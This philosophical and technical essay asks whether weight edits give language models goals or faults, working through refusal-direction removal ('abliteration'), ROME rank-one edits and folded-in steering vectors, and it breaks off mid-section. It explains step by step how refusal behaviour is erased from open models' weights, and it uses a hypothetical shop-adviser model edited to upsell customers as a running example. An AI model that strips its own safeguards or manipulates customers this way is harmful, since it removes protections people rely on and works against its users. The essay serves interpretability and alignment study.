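# Dispositions made by editing a model's weights: goals or malfunctions?

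## The question, the terms and the Swampman case

A weight edit changes a trained AI model without training it on the new behaviour. Someone computes new values for the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and writes them in directly. One calculation can replace a great many weights, and from then on the model behaves differently in every conversation. Engineers have used such edits to make chat models stop refusing requests. It is less clear how to describe the result. The edited model may have a new goal, or it may have a fault, as a car with a cut brake line does. It may also simply respond differently, so that neither word fits.

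Suppose there are two copies of a chat model that advises shoppers. An engineer trains the first copy on thousands of conversations in which the assistant talks customers into buying the more expensive product, until the model does this reliably. A second engineer shows the other copy no such conversations, but instead compares the internal numbers of the trained copy with those of the original, averages the difference, and writes the average into the second copy. Both models now push the more expensive product, and no test anyone has run distinguishes them. Many people would say that the trained model has acquired the goal of getting customers to spend more. Does the edited model have that goal too?

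Most of this recipe already exists. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) ran a base model and its retrained twin on identical prompts, averaged the differences between their internal states, and added the average to a model's internal states as it ran. Making the addition permanent takes one more step. Even if two models behave the same on the tests, they may work differently inside. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that retraining a model and adding a fixed vector to its internal states can produce different input-output mappings, so two models may agree on the inputs tested and differ on others.

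The answer affects how people should deal with the model. If the edited model has a goal, they should expect it to find another way to get customers to spend when the usual one is blocked, perhaps in settings nobody tested. If it has a fault, they should expect less consistent behavior and look for a part to repair.

### Weights, activations and training

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, explain neural networks using an imaginary credit-scoring program called SmartCredit. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, does some arithmetic on them and passes the result on. The weight on each connection sets how much one unit's output counts for the next. The program's makers train it by giving it old credit cases and comparing its scores with those that human assessors gave. After each comparison, the program adjusts its weights slightly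 to reduce the error. With different training data, the same network could have learned to guess people's favourite films.

Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular input. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay the same unless someone retrains or edits the model.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a running list of numbers for each token. This list is the residual stream. As Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set it out, the list starts as a stored code for the token, and every layer then adds to it twice. Attention brings in information from the current and earlier tokens, and a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the list for that token alone:

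stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Since everything gets added to one list, the list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers suspect that concepts correspond to directions in that space. Arditi and colleagues found a direction associated with refusal by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when they erased this direction from the activations, and refused harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga, when they added it.

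In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) distinguishes two methods of fine-tuning. One trains the model on examples of the wanted behaviour, and the other uses rewards, which are scores on the model's own outputs, to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

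Reinforcement learning is learning from rewards. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, contrasts it with supervised learning, in which the system receives the correct output for each input. A reinforcement learner receives only a score, which may be good or bad. In the standard set-up, its output also affects what it encounters next, so an action that brings no reward now can lead to one later. This effect on later inputs will matter for deciding which kinds of training produce goals.

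A weight edit changes a model's dispositions without training. The method of Arditi and colleagues, for example, requires neither stepwise optimisation of the weights nor examples of harmful answers. The host model is the trained model that receives the edit, and it could already do nearly everything it can do afterwards.

### Disposition, function, goal and malfunction

A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way to certain inputs. Sugar has a disposition to dissolve in water, and a chat model may have a disposition to apologise. The word does not imply that the response is good, useful or intended, so it is a safe term for what an edit produces.

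The function of a part or system is what it is supposed to do, which it may fail to do. The heart's function is to pump blood. It also reliably makes a thumping noise, but that is not part of its function. A heart that stops pumping still has its function but fails to perform it, which is a malfunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) says that a part can have the function of doing something even when damage has left it with no disposition to do it. Malfunction therefore always presupposes a function, so calling an edited model broken requires saying what it was supposed to do.

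A goal is an outcome toward which a whole system directs its behaviour. Butlin treats functions and goals as two different ways of being subject to a standard. He points out that a heart's activity can go well or badly by the standard of its function, but the heart is not an agent and has no goals. Likewise, the image classifier AlexNet has the function of sorting pictures into a thousand categories, but Butlin argues that it has no goals.

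Observers of animals start with a fair idea of their goals, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating account for many of them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that there is no such list for language models. The obvious candidate, reducing the error measured in training, is too abstract to help much in describing a model's goals. Researchers have tried to infer goals from behaviour and to find them in internal states, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) identifies technical and conceptual problems with both approaches. Part of the difficulty is disagreement over what would make it true that a model has a particular goal.

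On a historical account, a feature's past determines its function. The heart's function is to pump because pumping by earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce, which is why hearts exist today. A past like this, in which a feature persists because of its effects, is a selection history. Some versions of the view count learning and conditioning as well as biological evolution. Butlin applies the idea to goals, and holds that a system has a goal only if it has a particular kind of history of learning or selection. Training might supply that history for an AI model. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as a form of artificial selection of weights, but one that moves the weights toward lower error, whereas mutations in nature are random.

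On a structural account, a system's goals depend only on its present organisation and dispositions, so two systems alike in those respects have the same goals, whatever their pasts. The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* draws this contrast between "historically-optimized" and "structurally-optimized" things. The first term applies only if some process did the optimising, while the second applies if assuming a purpose predicts the thing's behaviour well, as assuming that a chess grandmaster wants to win predicts the grandmaster's moves.

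### Swampman

The best-known test of whether history matters is a story by the American philosopher Donald Davidson. He told it in "Knowing One's Own Mind", a lecture he gave on 28 March 1986 and published in 1987; Language Log's *Retraction Watch* reprints the passage. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his physical replica, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, returns the greetings of Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy there, and nobody notices a difference.

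Davidson held that there is still a difference. Swampman cannot recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. When he says "house", the sound does not mean house, because he did not learn it in a setting that could give it that meaning. Davidson could not even see how Swampman could mean anything by his sounds or have any thoughts.

Davidson meant the story to show that what people mean and think depends partly on their past dealings with the world, not just on their present physical state. He did not rule out that an accidental or artificial creature could think, and he added in a note that Swampman only needs time to acquire the right causal history. He had in mind a history of learning words and meeting things, which differs somewhat from the selection history that later writers put in its place.

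Those writers mostly used the story for the opposite purpose, as an objection to theories that make thought depend on a history of selection. *What Really Lives in the Swamp* summarises the objection: a creature physically identical to Davidson but without that history would of course see, plan and wonder, so the theories must be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on these theories Swampman has no beliefs or desires about anything, which many people find very hard to accept. The point about desires bears on goals, because if Swampman wants nothing when he walks up to Davidson's front door, then behaviour and inner organisation together are not enough for a goal.

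Functions and malfunctions raise the same problem, and an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a case of each. In 1976, before Swampman, Christopher Boorse imagined a population of rabbits that came together by accident, and claimed that their parts would still have functions. Fred Dretske imagined a freak storm in a junkyard that assembles an exact copy of his old Toyota, except that the needle of the fuel gauge doesn't track the fuel level. Dretske denied that the gauge is broken, though it seems to be, because nothing had designed it to do anything.

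Historical and structural accounts each face a problem. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* considers gas particles that briefly drift into the shape "1+1=2". On a historical account, the shape can be meaningless, but then Swampman's first words must be meaningless too. If a structural account implies that Swampman has thoughts, it seems to imply that the gas has a meaning as well. Some defenders of historical accounts reply that Swampman doesn't think, and others that such an improbable creature doesn't matter to the theory.

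### Where an edited model differs

An edited model resembles Swampman in that it may have a disposition without an ordinary history of learning. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply the Swampman case to AI systems in general. They ask whether internal states can be about things only if they have the right origin, or whether learning, design and a stable role in the system would be enough. For an edited model, the question applies to one part of a system whose other parts have an ordinary training history.

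Training produced nearly all of the host model, including its grasp of language and the internal directions that an edit works on. A closer parallel than Swampman would be Davidson himself, if a much smaller bolt had rearranged a few of his nerve cells and given him a new habit. His words would still mean what they always had. Only the habit would have no history, and it would rely on abilities he had developed before the strike.

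Unlike the lightning that created Swampman, a person who edits a model's weights chooses the change for its effect. That intention may be enough to give the result a function, as a designer's intention does for a trackpad. Cappelen and Dever list three possible sources of an AI system's purpose: its designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the system, and the goal of the humans and the system taken together. A deployment function is one that a system has because people design, deploy or use it for something. An edited model can easily have two conflicting deployment functions, as when a company trains it to refuse requests and someone else edits it to remove the refusals.

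Such models exist. Arditi and colleagues worked on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) applied the same removal to GPT-OSS-20B, an openly downloadable OpenAI model. A philosopher may decline to build a theory around Swampman because his existence would take a miracle, but that is no reason to leave out software that people can run.

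### Three kinds of edit

In the *removal case*, the editor deletes the refusal direction from the weights, so that the model's components no longer write it into the residual stream. This edit, popularly called abliteration, removes a disposition that fine-tuning had given the host model. It is a further question whether the edit also gives the model something, such as the goal of complying with every request.

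In the *rewrite case*, an editor makes a rank-one edit, which adds the product of a column vector and a row vector to one weight matrix. The row vector picks out an internal input, and the column vector supplies the new output for it. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on image generators, describes a change of this form as a fixed direction whose strength depends on the input. Suppose the editor uses such an edit to change a trait, say from modest to boastful, or to reverse a moral judgment, so that a model that condemned lying to spare someone's feelings now approves of it. The new disposition replaces the old one in the same place.

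The *added-vector case* starts from a steering vector, a fixed vector that shifts a model's behaviour when someone adds it to the activations. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes one common way to make a steering vector, which is to subtract the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt, such as "Love" and "Hate". Normally the effect ends when the engineer stops adding the vector. In the added-vector case, the editor folds the vector in, which means storing it permanently in the model.

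Two papers seem to disagree about whether this is possible, but the difference is mostly in wording. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) states that a constant addition cannot be absorbed into the weights, while *Why Steering Works* (2026) writes it as a change to a bias. A weight matrix multiplies its input, so what it contributes varies with the input and cannot be a constant. A bias is a set of stored numbers that a layer adds whatever the input, so it can hold the vector. If a layer has no bias, the editor must add one.

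For any of these edits, it makes sense to establish first what changed inside the host model, then how far the new disposition reaches, and only then to apply each account of goals and functions. A tester who knows what changed knows where to look. The removal edit acts wherever the model would have written the refusal direction, a rank-one edit acts when its internal input is present, and a folded-in vector acts all the time. Reach covers whether the disposition persists under new wording, new tasks and obstacles, and whether the edit had off-target effects, meaning unintended changes in behaviour. Without those findings, there is little to apply an account to. For example, a model that has merely lost the phrase "I'm sorry" from the start of its replies is a poor candidate for a new goal on any account, so arguing about its history first would waste effort.

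## Working out what an edit changed

The formula for each of the three edits is short enough to work through by hand, using vectors of two numbers instead of the thousands in a real model. The arithmetic shows which inputs an edit affects and how much of the new behaviour still comes from the host model.

### Vectors and matrices

A vector is a list of numbers. The vector (3, 4) is also an arrow that runs three units across and four up, and by Pythagoras its length is 5. The dot product of two vectors is the number you get by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For (3, 4) and (1, 2), it is 3 + 8 = 11. When the dot product is zero, the two arrows are at right angles. When one of the vectors has length one, the dot product is the amount of the other vector that lies along it.

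A weight matrix is a grid of numbers that turns an input vector into an output vector. Each input number multiplies the corresponding column, and the output is the sum of the results. If a matrix W has the columns (5, 0) and (−4, 3), the input (1, 1) gives the output (5, 0) + (−4, 3) = (1, 3), and the input (2, 0) gives (10, 0). Every output is a mixture of the columns, so an editor who changes the columns changes what the matrix can produce.

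A raised T turns a column into a row, so if r and x are columns, rᵀx is their dot product. A column times a row gives a matrix whose columns are all multiples of the same vector. For example, the column (1, 2) times the row (3, 0) gives a matrix with the columns (3, 6) and (0, 0). Such a matrix has rank one, which is why the edit is called a rank-one edit.

### Removing a direction

The removal edit comes from Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3). In every model, a single direction controlled most of the refusing.

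Finding such a direction takes little more than subtraction. Suppose a model's activations average (4, 5) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the refusal direction r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one.

To erase r from an activation x, measure how much of x lies along r and subtract that much of r:

x′ = x − r(rᵀx)

An engineer can do this to the activations every time the model runs. The weight edit applies the same subtraction once, to the columns of a weight matrix W:

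W′ = W − r rᵀW

One column of W is (5, 0). Its dot product with r is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, so its component along r is 3r, or (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting that component leaves (3.2, −2.4). The dot product of this new column with r is 1.92 − 1.92 = 0, so the two are at right angles. The other column of W, (−4, 3), was already at right angles to r, so the edit doesn't change it. A column that pointed exactly along r, such as (3, 4), would become (0, 0).

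Editing the weights has the same effect as erasing r from the matrix's output on every run. If z is the input to the matrix, then

W′z = Wz − r(rᵀWz)

The left side is the output of the edited matrix, and the right side is the original output with r erased. For the input (1, 1), the original matrix gives (1, 3), which contains three units of r. Erasing them leaves (−0.8, 0.6). The edited matrix, whose columns are (3.2, −2.4) and (−4, 3), gives the same result directly. The residual stream is a running sum of such outputs, so if no component adds any of r, the sum never contains any. Arditi and colleagues conclude that whatever they measured with the temporary change also holds exactly for a model with edited weights.

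The edit removes one dimension out of thousands, and each component still adds whatever it used to add at right angles to r. In the largest Llama 3 model that Arditi and colleagues edited, the score on a broad knowledge exam fell from 79.9 to 79.8 and the score on school mathematics problems fell from 91.2 to 90.8, but the score on a truthfulness test fell by about two points.

It is less clear what the missing dimension represented. Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction after its effect, and they note that it might represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning. The method cannot settle this, as the example shows. The harmful average, (4, 5), contains 6.4 units of r, and the harmless average, (1, 1), contains 1.4. Erasing r turns both into (0.16, −0.12), because they differed only along r. An editor who wanted to delete the model's response to harm could start from the same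 two sets of requests as one who wanted to delete its recognition of harm, and both would compute the same r.

The difference between the two deletions matters when judging goals, because a model that can no longer detect harm has lost an ability, while one that detects harm and answers anyway has lost only the refusal response. Requests still differ in the remaining dimensions, so an edited model may well continue to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues cite two other groups who hold that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, which would support the view that the edit removes only the refusal response.

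Removing r also destroys information. The columns (5, 0), (6.2, 1.6) and (3.2, −2.4) all end up as (3.2, −2.4), because they differ only in how much of r they contain. A tester who has only the edited matrix might work out which direction is missing, since the matrix's outputs never contain it, but can't recover how much of it each column used to have.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* multiplies the subtracted term in the same formula by a number a between 0 and 1, so the edit can remove only part of the direction. With a = 0.5, the column (5, 0) becomes (4.1, −1.2) and keeps half of its r. Adding the term instead of subtracting it amplifies the direction. With a = 1, the column then becomes (6.8, 2.4), which has twice as much r. The column (−4, 3) stays the same in both cases because it contains no r. Amplification can therefore strengthen a tendency that the host model already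 has, but not create one. In the paper's experiments, amplifying a direction for brevity cut the average reply to a request for a brief summary from 108 tokens to 61.

### Rewriting one association

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) wanted to know where a language model stores a fact such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle." In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

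Meng and colleagues began with a thousand statements that the model GPT-2 XL could complete correctly. On average, it gave the right word a probability of 27%. They then added random noise to the words that named the subject, and the probability fell to about 8.5%. In a third run they kept the noise but restored the original activation at a single point, and recorded how far the probability of the right word recovered. Restoring an activation just before the answer helped, as expected. Restoring one in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, also helped, which was more surprising. There, the MLP blocks mattered much more than attention. They concluded that a middle-layer MLP works like a lookup, which takes in something that identifies the subject and puts out what the model has memorised about it.

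An MLP block has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear step, produces a vector that Meng and colleagues treat as a key. The second, W, turns the key into the block's output, which they treat as the value stored under that key. The editor wants one chosen key, k, to give a new value, v\*, while changing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

The edit follows from those two wishes. Write all the stored keys as the columns of one large matrix K, and their values as the columns of another, V. Assume that training has made W the best fit, so that the squared differences between WK and V add up to the smallest possible total. A best fit of this kind always satisfies

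WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

The matrix C summarises which keys are common and which resemble each other. Nobody has a list of the keys a model stores, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

The new matrix W′ should fit the old pairs as well as it can, given that W′k must equal v\*. By the standard method for best fits under a condition, the condition adds one term to the equation:

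W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Here Λ is a column vector whose value is still unknown. Subtracting the equation for W from the equation for W′ gets rid of V:

(W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of C, and using the fact that C is symmetric, gives

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The change is a column times a row, although nothing in the two wishes asked for that form. To find Λ, apply W′ to k and require the result to be v\*. This gives Wk + Λ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk) = v\*. The expression in the outer brackets is a single number, so one can divide by it:

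Λ = (v\* − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The top of the fraction is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix gives now.

As a small example, suppose W and C are both the identity matrix, which has the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) and returns every input unchanged. The editor wants k = (1, 0) to give v\* = (0, 1). The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1) and the divisor is 1, so Λ = (−1, 1). Multiplying Λ by the row, (1, 0), gives a matrix with the columns (−1, 1) and (0, 0). Adding this to W gives a matrix with the columns (0, 1) and (0, 1).

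The key (1, 0) now gives (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1), because it is at right angles to k. The input (0.6, 0.8) used to give (0.6, 0.8) and now gives (0, 1.4). It overlaps with k by 0.6, so it receives 0.6 of the change. If (1, 0) stood for the Space Needle and (0.6, 0.8) for a similar tower, an edit that moved the Space Needle to Paris would also shift the output for the other tower part of the way toward Paris.

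A realistic C reduces this problem for some inputs but shifts it to others. Suppose the matrix stores only two keys, (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the editor wants to change the value of (1, 0) as before. The keys overlap, so the simple edit would also change the value of (1, 1). For these two keys, however, C has the columns (2, 1) and (1, 1), and C⁻¹k is (1, −1). That row has a dot product of zero with (1, 1), so the value of (1, 1) does not change. But the output for (0, 1), which was not a stored key, changes from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The formula protects the values of keys that are common in the sample text, while the values of unusual keys can change. A tester looking for off-target effects should therefore try text unlike Wikipedia. Even common keys are not entirely protected, because a real model has to handle far more subjects than its vectors have dimensions.

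The formula needs a key and a value. To get the key, Meng and colleagues ran the model on short random texts that ended in the subject's name and averaged the results. There is no formula for the value, so they ran a numerical search for a vector that, when put in place of the block's output, made the model likely to complete the sentence with the new answer. The search also penalised any change in the model's predictions about what kind of thing the subject is. It adjusted only this vector, not the weights, but the finished edit still contains a product of optimisation.

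Meng and colleagues tested the edit by inserting thousands of false statements into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The edited model almost always ranked the new answer above the original when prompted with the edit's wording, and it did so for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it still ranked the original answer higher 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Fine-tuning a single layer on the same statements worked just as well for the edit's wording, but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

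A ROME edit works in only one direction. Editing the sentence "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so an editor who wants to change both has to make two edits. The subject of the second sentence is "the iconic landmark in Seattle", which produces a different key, so the first edit hardly acts on it. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements rather than facts about places, taking the key from the phrase that describes the action.

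Rewriting an association leaves something extra in the weights, unlike removing a direction, which leaves a gap. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) split edited matrices into sums of rank-one pieces and sorted these by size. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece was nearly parallel to the edit. When they deleted the largest few pieces, the model went back to its original answer in up to 94% of cases. The best results for other models were 80% for both GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen 2.5. They did this without the original weights or any information about the edited fact. In most cases, then, the old association was still in the matrix and the edit had only overridden it. In a separate test, they trained a model to name the inserted answer from the edited matrix alone, with up to 99% accuracy.

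### Adding a constant push

Steering vectors come from the same kind of subtraction as the refusal direction. *From Weights to Activations* credits the method of contrasting two prompts to a 2023 paper by Turner and colleagues. Rimsky and colleagues then averaged the difference over many examples, which makes the vector more reliable.

A layer with a bias b computes Wz + b from its input z. Steering adds αv to the result, where v is the steering vector and the number α sets its strength. Since it makes no difference which terms one adds first,

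(Wz + b) + αv = Wz + (b + αv)

Replacing the stored bias b with b + αv therefore produces the steered output for every input, without any intervention while the model runs.

Let W be the identity matrix again, with b = (1, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 2. The push αv is (1.2, 1.6), so the new bias is (2.2, 2.6). The input (5, 0) used to give (6, 1) and now gives (7.2, 2.6). The input (−4, 3) used to give (−3, 4) and now gives (−1.8, 5.6). The edit moves these and all other outputs by (1.2, 1.6). It leaves W and the differences between the layer's outputs unchanged. The outputs for (5, 0) and (−4, 3) still differ by (9, −3).

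The editor can put the vector in the bias of an MLP block or add it to the residual stream just after the block, with the same result. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* points out that this holds for a freely chosen fixed vector. When the vector depends on the activations, the place matters because different information is available at each one.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used a folded-in vector to make a model more truthful. Attention consists of many separate units called heads, and they looked for the heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. In each of those heads, they pushed the activations in the direction from the average for false answers to the average for true ones. Each push passes through a fixed matrix into the residual stream, so the pushes in a layer add up to one constant vector. They gave the formula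 for storing that vector in the bias of the attention output, and released a version of Llama 2 with the push built in. They also applied the push to Alpaca while it ran, and its score for answers that were both true and informative rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

A constant push can still change behaviour suddenly. In *CBMAS*, Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (2026) increased α in small steps in GPT-2, a small model, and looked for the point where its preference between two answers flipped. A model that always picks the highest-scoring word can switch answers after a tiny change in the scores. A tester who tries only one strength could therefore miss a disposition that appears at a slightly higher one.

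Subtracting a fixed amount of the refusal direction, r, has a different effect from removing it. In the earlier example, the harmful average was (4, 5) and the harmless average was (1, 1). Subtracting five units of r from every activation moves the harmful average to (1, 1), where the harmless average was. But it also moves the harmless average to (−2, −3), which may be unlike any activation that occurred in training. Removal moves both averages to (0.16, −0.12), because it subtracts however much of r each activation contains. Arditi and colleagues found that removal disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary text less than constant pushes like this one did. According to *Why Steering Works*, models lose coherence mainly when a push moves their activations outside the region typical of training.

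The rank-one edit also pushes by an amount that depends on the input. To compare it with a constant push, suppose one editor stores the change from the Space Needle example, (−1, 1), as a bias and another uses it in the rank-one edit.

| Input | Push from the bias | Push from the rank-one edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | none |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (−1, 1) | (−0.6, 0.6) |
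| (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |

For the last input, the rank-one edit pushes in the opposite direction. But if every input that reaches the layer has the same overlap with the row, the edit adds the same vector every time, just as the bias does. For example, if the first number is always 1, as in (1, 0), (1, 3) and (1, −2), the edit always adds (−1, 1). How selective a rank-one edit is therefore depends on the inputs it receives from the host model, so we can't tell from the formula alone how far the new disposition reaches.

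### What the host model still does

Removal takes away a response, a rewrite redirects one, and a vector folded into the weights biases all responses. These edits differ in what the editor chooses.

| Edit | Change to the output for input z | When the change is zero | What the editor chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | −r(rᵀWz) | when the original output contains none of r | the direction |
| Rewrite | Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀz | when z has no overlap with the row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ | the key and its new value |
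| Added vector | αv | never | the vector and its strength |

Removal is also a rank-one change to each matrix, with r as the column and −rᵀW as the row. But the row comes from the matrix itself, so the edit can only cancel what that matrix was already doing. In a rewrite, the editor chooses the new value freely, so the layer can give an output it never gave for that input before.

None of the edits contains the behaviour people notice afterwards. The refusal direction holds no information about how to answer a harmful request, and Arditi and colleagues needed no examples of such answers to find it. When the model stops refusing, it answers the request, which it was already able and inclined to do. Whether the edited model has a goal of complying with every request depends on that existing inclination at least as much as on the edit.

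After a rewrite, the model also makes related claims that the edit didn't specify. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL so that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The model then wrote that Curie had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit had supplied only "medicine". Lister and the vaccine came from associations the model had learned in training, and nobody had checked whether they were true of Curie.

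The clearest evidence for added vectors comes from image generators. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* examined six image models that reinforcement learning had improved, for example at drawing requested words. For each model, the researchers fitted a small set of fixed vectors to imitate the improved version. Adding these vectors to the original model recovered 90% to 96% of the improvement. The vectors were the same for every prompt, so they could not contain the words to be drawn. Those had to come from the original model, whose later layers combined the vectors with activations that depended on the prompt.

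The same experiments are relevant to the edited shop adviser, whose engineer averaged the differences between a trained copy and the original. Vectors that the researchers computed by averaging, without any fitting, recovered between 12% and 79% of the improvement. If chat models are similar, the shop adviser's averaged vector may carry over only part of what the trained copy learned. The two shop models would then differ on some requests that nobody has tried.

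Further training can also undo an edit's effect while leaving the edit almost intact in the weights. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, the removal edit lowered the average refusal rate of five models from 90% to 6%. The researchers then fine-tuned the edited models on ordinary instructions and answers, of which roughly one in a thousand was a refusal. The refusal rate rose to 61%, and one model refused as often as it had before the edit. Yet the training had reversed less than 1% of the change to the weights. The models were refusing through some other mechanism, which the researchers did not trace. When the researchers instead trained the edited models with rewards, on different data, the refusal rate was only 7%. An intact edit therefore doesn't prove that a model still has the disposition the edit gave it.

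## Testing how far an edited disposition reaches

How far an edited disposition reaches depends on the host model as well as the formula, so it needs testing. For the edited shop adviser, which pushes the more expensive product, four tests would show how much else the edit changed.

1. In the *wording test*, the tester rephrases the requests and sets new tasks, such as writing a product description. If the model still favours the expensive product, the edit changed something that many inputs share. If it doesn't, the edit changed only the response to particular phrases.
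2. In the *instruction test*, the tester tells the model to do the opposite, for example to recommend the cheapest product that will do the job. If the push survives, it is strong enough to compete with a direct order. If it disappears, the edit may have changed only a default. But a salesman who likes to upsell may also stop when the manager tells him to, so failing this test doesn't rule out a goal.
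3. In the *inference test*, the tester asks about related matters, such as whether the expensive product is better value. If those answers have changed to fit, the new disposition is connected to the rest of the model's reasoning. If they haven't, it is isolated.
4. In the *obstacle test*, the tester blocks the usual route, say by making the expensive product unavailable. If the model now suggests a costly accessory or a long warranty, its behaviour is directed at getting customers to spend. If it goes on recommending the missing product, or gives ordinary advice, the edit produced a habit.

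The tester should also run each test on the unedited host model. A small model may be unable to combine two facts even without the edit, in which case its failure is not evidence about the edit. Even a model that passes all four tests may lack a goal on a historical account, because on that account having a goal also depends on where the disposition came from.

### New wording and new tasks

Rank-one edits can do badly on the wording test. *CounterMoral* contains about 1,200 moral edits, many of them deliberately odd, such as changing "cheating demonstrates dishonesty" to "cheating demonstrates resourcefulness". With the original wording, ROME made the new word GPT-2 XL's top prediction almost every time. That rate fell to 79% when the testers changed the verb, as in "cheating showcases", and to 27% when they changed the description of the action, as in "bending the rules during an exam".

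The verb comes after the phrase that supplies the key, so changing the verb doesn't affect the key, but describing the action differently does. Training on the same statements with LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, reached further, scoring 86% on the new descriptions. So an edited model and a trained model can behave the same on the original sentence but differently on most paraphrases of it.

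The same subject name can produce a different key when the words before it change. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, by comparing the keys from original and reworded prompts. Their cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one) was about 0.8 at layer 5 and about 0.5 at layer 25. Edits at layer 5 gave the new answer to 92.5% of reworded questions, compared with 31.7% for edits at layer 20. The same editing formula therefore produces a narrower disposition when it is applied at a later layer.

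The choice of key can also make an edit broad. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, used r-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, and took the key from the word "I". One edit made the model complete "I usually feel more persuaded by" with "factual" instead of "emotionally". They made twelve such edits for each personality trait in the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into pairs of types such as Thinking and Feeling.

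They then had the edited models reply to remarks from a collection of emotional conversations, a different task. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored how strongly the replies expressed the trait. In Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, the score for Thinking rose from 0.365 to 0.620. Fine-tuning on more than ten thousand examples gave 0.610. Mistral 7B's scores rose much less, from 0.381 to 0.444 for Thinking and from 0.476 to 0.485 for Extraversion.

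The edit carried over to a new task, at least in the smaller model, but it may have changed the model's tone without changing what persuades it. In one example, someone says they are watching TV after a good day at work. The unedited model replies "You're doing great!", and the model edited for Thinking replies "You have an interesting perspective" and asks what they like to watch. The second reply is cooler, but it doesn't rely on facts or arguments any more than the first.

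The removal edit generalizes more easily to new wording. Harmful requests on very different subjects all tend to produce the refusal direction, so a single edit can stop most refusals.

Steering vectors are less dependable, even on questions much like the ones used to compute them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set, Braun computed a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. On average, the vectors made the intended answer more likely, but they made it less likely on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets.

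An average vector can push a model away from the intended answer on some of the questions used to compute it. Suppose two questions need the changes (4, 0) and (−2, 1) to produce the intended answer. Their average is (1, 0.5), and its dot product with (−2, 1) is −1.5, so the vector pushes the model the wrong way on the second question. Braun found that vectors worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. Seven different kinds of prompt for computing the vectors gave about equally unreliable results, which suggests that some behaviours don't correspond to one direction.

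Braun added the vectors while the model ran, which matches folding a vector into the weights only if the vector is added at every token. Braun also measured changes in the scores of the two answers, and a small change in the wrong direction may not change which answer the model gives. Still, the shop adviser with the folded-in vector might favor the expensive product on average but become more likely to recommend the cheap one in some conversations.

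### Instructions to the contrary

Hwang and colleagues also told their edited Qwen model to show the opposite trait. They scored its robustness as

R = 1 / |p − 0.5|

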